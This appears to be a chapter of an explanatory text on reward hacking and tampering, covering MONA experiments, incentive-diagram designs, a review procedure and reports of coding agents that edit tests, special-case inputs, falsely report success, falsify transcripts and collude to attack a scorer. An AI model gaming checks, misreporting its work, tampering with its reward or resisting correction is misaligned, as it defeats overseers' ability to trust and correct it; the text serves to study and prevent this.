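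In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar aim with language models, and they consider decoupled approval to rest on stronger assumptions. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan. At least two steps of the plan are each necessary for the reward but not enough alone. For example, an agent might block a camera and then exploit the missing view. Such plans can be hard for an overseer to recognise, and MONA is meant to work even when nobody recognises them.

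A MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. As in Hudson's corrigibility transformation, the agent looks only one step ahead. It can still carry out a long plan, as long as the overseer sees how each step is useful.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper applies the path test to this objective. When a MONA agent acts, it has a control incentive on the state that directly results, the immediate reward and the approval. It has none on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. The path A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃ no longer ends at a payoff, because the MONA agent doesn't choose its first action to maximize R₃. The only paths that still end at a payoff are A₁ → S₂ → rᴵ and A₁ → S₂ → rᴬ, and they show only that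 incentives are possible.

The proof relies on an assumption that matters a great deal in practice, namely that no arrow runs from later states into the approval. The overseer may consider what will happen later, but must give approval before observing it.

In the worked example, suppose the overseer knows which signs the user intends and can foresee what the agent will collect after each first move.

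| First move | Immediate reward | Overseer's forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Go round the user | −0.5 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Set both to +1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The agent passes the user, receives the correction and collects two diamonds. On its first move, it gets no credit for the 5 points it would receive after editing the signs. If the user stands off the route, visiting the user scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and staying away scores −3, so the agent makes the detour, which the TI-ignoring agent did not.

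### Writing tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. For each programming problem, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated each test for validity and correctness but not for whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, with a small deduction for length. The model could therefore make this reward easier to earn by writing correct but trivial tests.

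The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the code later earned. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation and repeated each method with ten random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Later, it wrote code that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward during training than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

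The experiment was designed to make the problem easy to observe. The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it would have solved most problems from the start and had little to learn. The deduction for length also favoured code that did nothing. The comparison is still informative, because both models trained under the same conditions and both tried the trick. In a second experiment, on reviewing loan applications, ordinary training also produced a two-step hack, and MONA did not.

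### Blocking the camera

The third experiment uses a small board with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, so it does best by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

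Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the best policy for a corrected reward function, which subtracts 1 for a second box. The approval for an action was the value of continuing with that policy, with random errors added in some runs. They then varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimized. An agent that looked one step ahead did not block the camera, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With larger errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking.

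In a variant with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, it could optimize further ahead before it began to hack. Designers of a real system could use this result only if they knew how many steps the shortest hack would take, which they usually don't.

They also trained a neural network on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data they released. The ordinarily trained agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agents hacked it in none and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath used the released data to check the published result, but did not repeat the experiment at full scale.

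MONA might have worked only because it kept the agents from discovering the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training stopped the blocking and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took when starting from scratch. However, the approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. The experiment shows that a one-step agent will follow a good forecast, but not who could provide one for a task that nobody knows how to do.

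### When the overseer waits for the result

An overseer who observes outcomes instead of forecasting them can restore the incentive to tamper. If the overseer in the worked example lets each plan run and bases approval on the reward the agent collects, the totals become 2 for passing the user, 2.5 for going round and 4.5 for editing the signs. These are the same as the standard agent's totals, so this agent also edits the signs. It still optimizes only one step, but the approval for that step now includes the later reward.

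In one of their language-model tasks, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task. The frozen model does not learn, so the agent cannot coordinate with its own later self. But the agent learned to influence the frozen model through the work it passed on, and the hacking returned.

They rank six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe.

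| Source of the approval | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task | Steps the overseer could use themselves |
| Overseer predicts how the agent will get on | Steps whose use the overseer can see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Also tricks the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
| Overseer finishes the task and reports the reward | Also nudging the overseer into completing a trick |
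| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| Agent finishes the task in reality | Everything an ordinary agent can gain from |

A forecast can be harmful even if it doesn't use observed outcomes, as the prediction market illustrates. Traders who notice that the agent has prepared a trick will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the action without knowing why it scores well. The ranking is an argument, supported by the frozen-model result. Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to measure how safety and performance change along the ranking.

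### Approval from a trained model

Heath began to do so on the camera board, using approvers that were exact, noisy, deliberately wrong or learned from data. The learned approver used two classifiers, one to estimate the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

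In the best run with a learned approver, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million. The absence of hacking is weak evidence, because an agent that seldom gets any box into the hole has had little chance to learn to push in two.

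Someone has to label examples of hacking to train this approver's classifier, but MONA is meant for cases where overseers can't recognise the hack. A classifier trained on known hacks might fail as the REALab detector did. One-step optimization would at least remove the agent's reason to prepare a way around the classifier in advance.

### What a limited overseer loses

If the overseer makes perfect forecasts, a MONA agent does as well as any agent could. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the forecasts equal the value of following an expert's policy from then on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better than the expert because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

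The agent misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In the worked example, suppose two more diamonds are out of reach, and fetching a cart would let the agent collect all four but reduces the reward by 1. Fetching the cart is worth 4 − 1 = 3, but an overseer who sees no use for it still forecasts 2, so the agent scores the trip at 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the cart behind. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move.

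A poor forecast can also leave a fault uncorrected. If the overseer doesn't realise that the signs are wrong and makes the same forecast for every first move, the agent chooses the move with the smallest penalty. It passes the user when the user is on its route, but when a visit would carry a penalty of 0.5, it stays away and collects rocks.

Because of this loss, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and to consider MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch them all.

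### Influencing the approver within one step

Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, which it can do by making the action look better than it is. For example, a chatbot can earn a high rating with a single reply that tells users what they want to hear.

Suppose the agent in the worked example describes each move to the overseer and presents its edit to the signs as a repair. If the overseer believes this and forecasts a value of 4, editing scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the agent prefers it to passing the user, which scores 2. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its actions can help the overseer but makes this kind of hack more likely. Decoupled approval wouldn't reliably prevent it either, because a persuasive case for one action raises the feedback on that action alone.

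Some hacks of the task itself also take only a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA gives it no reason to avoid this, so the reward for the code has to discourage it.

How much an agent can do in one step depends on how the designers define a step. An overseer can check a single line of code. But if a step is an instruction to another program that then works unsupervised for a day, one action could tamper with the feedback and complete the task before anyone judges it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can accurately evaluate. Shorter steps leave less room for hidden tampering, but they make the agent rely on the overseer's forecasts for more of its plan.

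## Combining the changes and checking what remains

A TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by editing its reward function, but it will still tape pictures over the camera. An agent rewarded for its beliefs doesn't tamper with the camera, but it may edit the function that scores those beliefs. Designers can prevent both kinds of tampering by combining the two changes.

### Belief-based rewards for a TI-ignoring agent

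In the combined design of Everitt and colleagues, the agent compares policies by

V(π) = E[R(Bₜ₊₁; θₜ) + … + R(Bₘ; θₜ) | present belief state, present predictive model, π].

The agent predicts the beliefs its current model would form under policy π, scores them with its current reward function θₜ, and plans as if neither the model nor the reward function will change. It therefore gains nothing by altering or preserving either one, or by covering the lens.

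We can see why the design needs both changes by putting all the opportunities to tamper into one version of the worked example. The starting signs are wrong again, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Besides the usual first moves, the agent can go round the user and tape four pictures of rocks over the lens, for a penalty of 0.6.

| Design | Pass the user | Go round the user | Set both to +1 | Cover the lens | Outcome by the intended signs |
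|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, scored by the later reward function | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.4 | −1 |
| Camera image, TI-ignoring | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Beliefs, TI-considering | −2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | −3 |
| Beliefs, TI-ignoring | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

Only the agent in the last row passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds. The design still needs a private, state-based reward function, a private predictive model, and a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

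Apart from history-based rewards, every design Everitt and colleagues study replaces a vulnerable variable with either its current value or a hidden variable that the agent can't influence. Designers can choose separately for each variable.

Everitt and colleagues' fallback design makes use of this. The agent learns its reward function by direct learning or from counterfactual feedback, but it is TI-ignoring about the learning process. Users can therefore replace that process if it stops responding to them, which helps with both a direct learner that dismisses corrections and a counterfactual agent. Until they replace it, the agent still plans for several possible answers. Designers have to keep an implemented reward function ready for the switch, which a direct learner would not otherwise need.

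### Combinations that conflict

An agent that protects its reward function from every change can't accept the user's corrections. Designers who want the agent to accept corrections but resist other changes have to give it a way to tell them apart, such as the designated channel in Hudson's transformation.

A less obvious conflict arises when an agent foresees changes to its predictive model but ignores changes to its reward function, a mixture that Everitt and colleagues note is possible in principle. Suppose engineers install a better model that lists its beliefs in a different order, and adjust the reward function to match. Together the changes are harmless, but the agent expects its old reward function to score the reordered beliefs incorrectly, so it would resist the update.

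A bonus for each correction received also undoes the TI-ignoring design, because rewards are then no longer state-based and the agent has a reason to provoke corrections.

Direct learning is awkward to combine with belief-based rewards because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, designers have to redefine the intended task as a function of the agent's belief state. Users know whether they want diamonds in the goal area, but they can hardly say which list of numbers they want in the agent's memory.

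### A review procedure

A reviewer can check a single design or a combination in five steps:

1. Redraw the diagram after the change, with one version for the world and another for the agent's objective. Include every arrow that exists in the world, even if it seems harmless. Everitt and colleagues' equations for the combined design, for example, leave out the agent's influence on later reward functions, which their earlier diagram includes. Restoring those arrows opens no path to the payoff, but a reviewer should confirm this by tracing them.
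2. Search for new paths. Every part that the change adds, such as an overseer, a detector or a program that calculates compensation, may be something the agent can influence. The search should include paths through the agent's later decisions and through other agents.
3. Test each assumption. For every arrow missing from the diagram, ask what prevents that influence in the real system, and look for a case where it occurs. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the task stays fixed and that the agent acts and observes only through well-defined channels.
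4. Ask what the agent would now pay for. Compare its expected payoff with and without a change to each variable. The TI-considering agent would pay up to 5 to avoid a correction, and the direct learner up to 2.5 for an answer.
5. Ask what could still be harmed without any incentive. Accidents, outside attacks and side effects all belong here, as does any variable that the designers have assumed to be stable.

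The path test helps mainly with the first two steps. The fourth step needs numbers, and the last needs knowledge of the system that incentive diagrams don't contain.

### Reports of agents that alter or probe their scorers

Coding agents are a good case for this procedure because their reward often depends on tests stored in the same place as their work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models' capabilities and risks, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that recent models had tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code.

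*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing programming tests to contradict the written specification. An honest solution then fails, so any pass shows that the model has departed from the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks, despite instructions to stop and report faulty tests. On a set with directly contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed mainly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some left the tests alone and wrote code that recognized particular test inputs, which is known as special-casing.

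Newer models may use different methods. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models impossible tasks derived from a simpler benchmark. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 1.7%. The models could edit the tests, but every pass came from special-casing and none left an edited test behind. This is a single-author preprint covering one company's models, so it doesn't show that test editing has disappeared.

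The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating on a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, where Grok had the highest probability, 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In a comparison by the security company Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and scores ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

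These are all tests designed to reveal cheating. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. If such an agent were trained on users' ratings, the false report would corrupt that feedback even if the tests weren't used as a reward.

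In the largest documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They worked together on general ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

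The agents already had a way to produce the required answer. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they got it, so they researched ways to falsify them. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This figure is approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and they were often unreliable.

As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so a reviewer has to consider what an agent may believe about its scorer as well as how the scorer works. The incident also shows how a safeguard can create a new path from an agent's actions to its score. A transcript check added to catch cheating does this if the agent can alter the transcript.

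### A coding agent that can edit its tests

Suppose an agent has to finish a program that currently passes six of its ten tests. Each passing test adds 1 to the agent's total. The agent can finish the program properly, which subtracts 3; edit the four failing tests, which subtracts 0.5; write special cases for them, which subtracts 1; or stop. These numbers are again made up.

In the diagram, the tests are the implemented reward function, and the program is the part of the world they assess. The intended path runs from the agent's action through the program to the reward. A tampering path runs through the tests. A third path runs through the environment where the tests run, because the agent may be able to change the tools that execute the tests or report their results.

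| What the agent does | Editable tests | Frozen copy | Counterfactual copy, with new inputs due | Approval by an overseer who understands the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the program | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Edit the failing tests | 9.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Write special cases | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With editable tests, the agent edits them. Each alternative closes that path, but they differ in what they leave open.

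#### A frozen copy

The designers save a copy of the tests before the agent starts and use it for scoring, so editing the tests no longer affects the reward. Zhong and colleagues similarly restored any modified tests before scoring. This worked particularly well for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not prevent special-casing. Restoring the tests would not have changed any of the passes that Ghosh recorded, because no model had left an edited test.

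Special-casing is gaming, because the agent exploits incomplete tests without changing them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also lists tampering with the tests and fitting code to the visible ones as separate reward-hacking behaviours. The gap between agents' results on visible tests and on held-out tests may widen in larger projects. Across the 30 programming tasks in *SpecBench* (2026), the 90th-percentile gap grew by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

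Hiding the tests removes the information the agent needs to write special cases. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. In the example, an agent that couldn't see the tests would accept a loss of up to 2 to see them, because special cases are worth 9 to it and honest work is worth 7.

The agent can also still tamper with inputs through the environment. If it changes the tools that run a test, even an unaltered test can give a false result. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) address this with a framework that runs the agent's code in an environment it treats as untrusted. A separate grader compares the outputs with expected answers that never enter that environment. The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks and then had agents attack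 them, with access to the grading code but not the answers. The framework rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the others exploited weak tests in the original tasks, which separating the grader from the environment cannot fix.

A frozen copy also preserves the designers' mistakes. If a test contradicts the specification, the agent needs a way to get the test corrected. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a human, which reduced GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Once users correct a test, the new frozen copy has to come from them, because a copy of the agent's working files would include the agent's edits.

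Finally, the agent has no reason to look after the tests in the working files. It will delete a slow set of tests if doing so saves it a little time, because the frozen copy gives the same score either way. The users then lose tests they may need after the agent has finished.

#### A counterfactual copy

A frozen copy of the tests ignores changes that users make while the agent works. The designers could instead use the tests that would have existed at the end if the agent had followed a default policy, such as leaving the program alone while the users maintained their tests as usual. This also prevents the agent's edits to the tests from affecting its reward, but it includes any changes the users would have made anyway.

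The table assumes that the users were about to give the four failing tests new inputs, which the agent can't predict. Special cases written for the old inputs would then fail, so the agent finishes the program instead. If the users had planned no change, the counterfactual copy would be identical to the frozen one and special cases would again score 9.

The agent still has an incentive to find out what the counterfactual tests contain. Knowing the new inputs would again be worth up to 2, so it might search the users' drafts. The copy also leaves out any test the users write after noticing the agent's special cases. The path through the execution environment remains unless the designers secure it separately.

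#### Step-by-step approval

With MONA, an overseer scores each code change before the tests run, based on how useful they expect it to be. If the reward consists only of this score and a penalty for the current step, editing a test earns the agent no credit for passing it later. An overseer who understands the code also gives no credit for special-casing the tests, so the agent finishes the program.

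The agent can still gain by influencing the overseer's judgement of the current step, which the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues does not rule out. If the agent can pass off its special cases as real work, their score rises from 5 to 9, so a misleading explanation can earn up to 2 more than finishing the program honestly. If the overseer waits for the results of the editable tests and bases approval on them, editing the tests scores 9.5 again.

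Judging each step separately also gives no protection if the designers treat a whole coding session as one step and reward the agent for the tests that pass at the end.

The three methods can work together. A frozen copy held by a separate grader would remove the credit for edits and make false test results harder to produce, while an overseer could look for special cases. The reviewer would then repeat the procedure, starting with what the overseer sees and whether the agent can alter it.

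### From the objective to the trained model

We can't tell what a model will pursue after training from what an agent would gain under the training objective. Everitt and colleagues say they deal only with "outer alignment", the question of whether the training objective is right, and leave aside whether the trained model pursues that objective.

In an early experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code in an environment it had not trained in. The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

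The setup was artificial, and Anthropic made no claim about how models of the time would behave in realistic use. But the model had learned the behaviour elsewhere in its training, so correcting only the final environment's objective might not have removed it.
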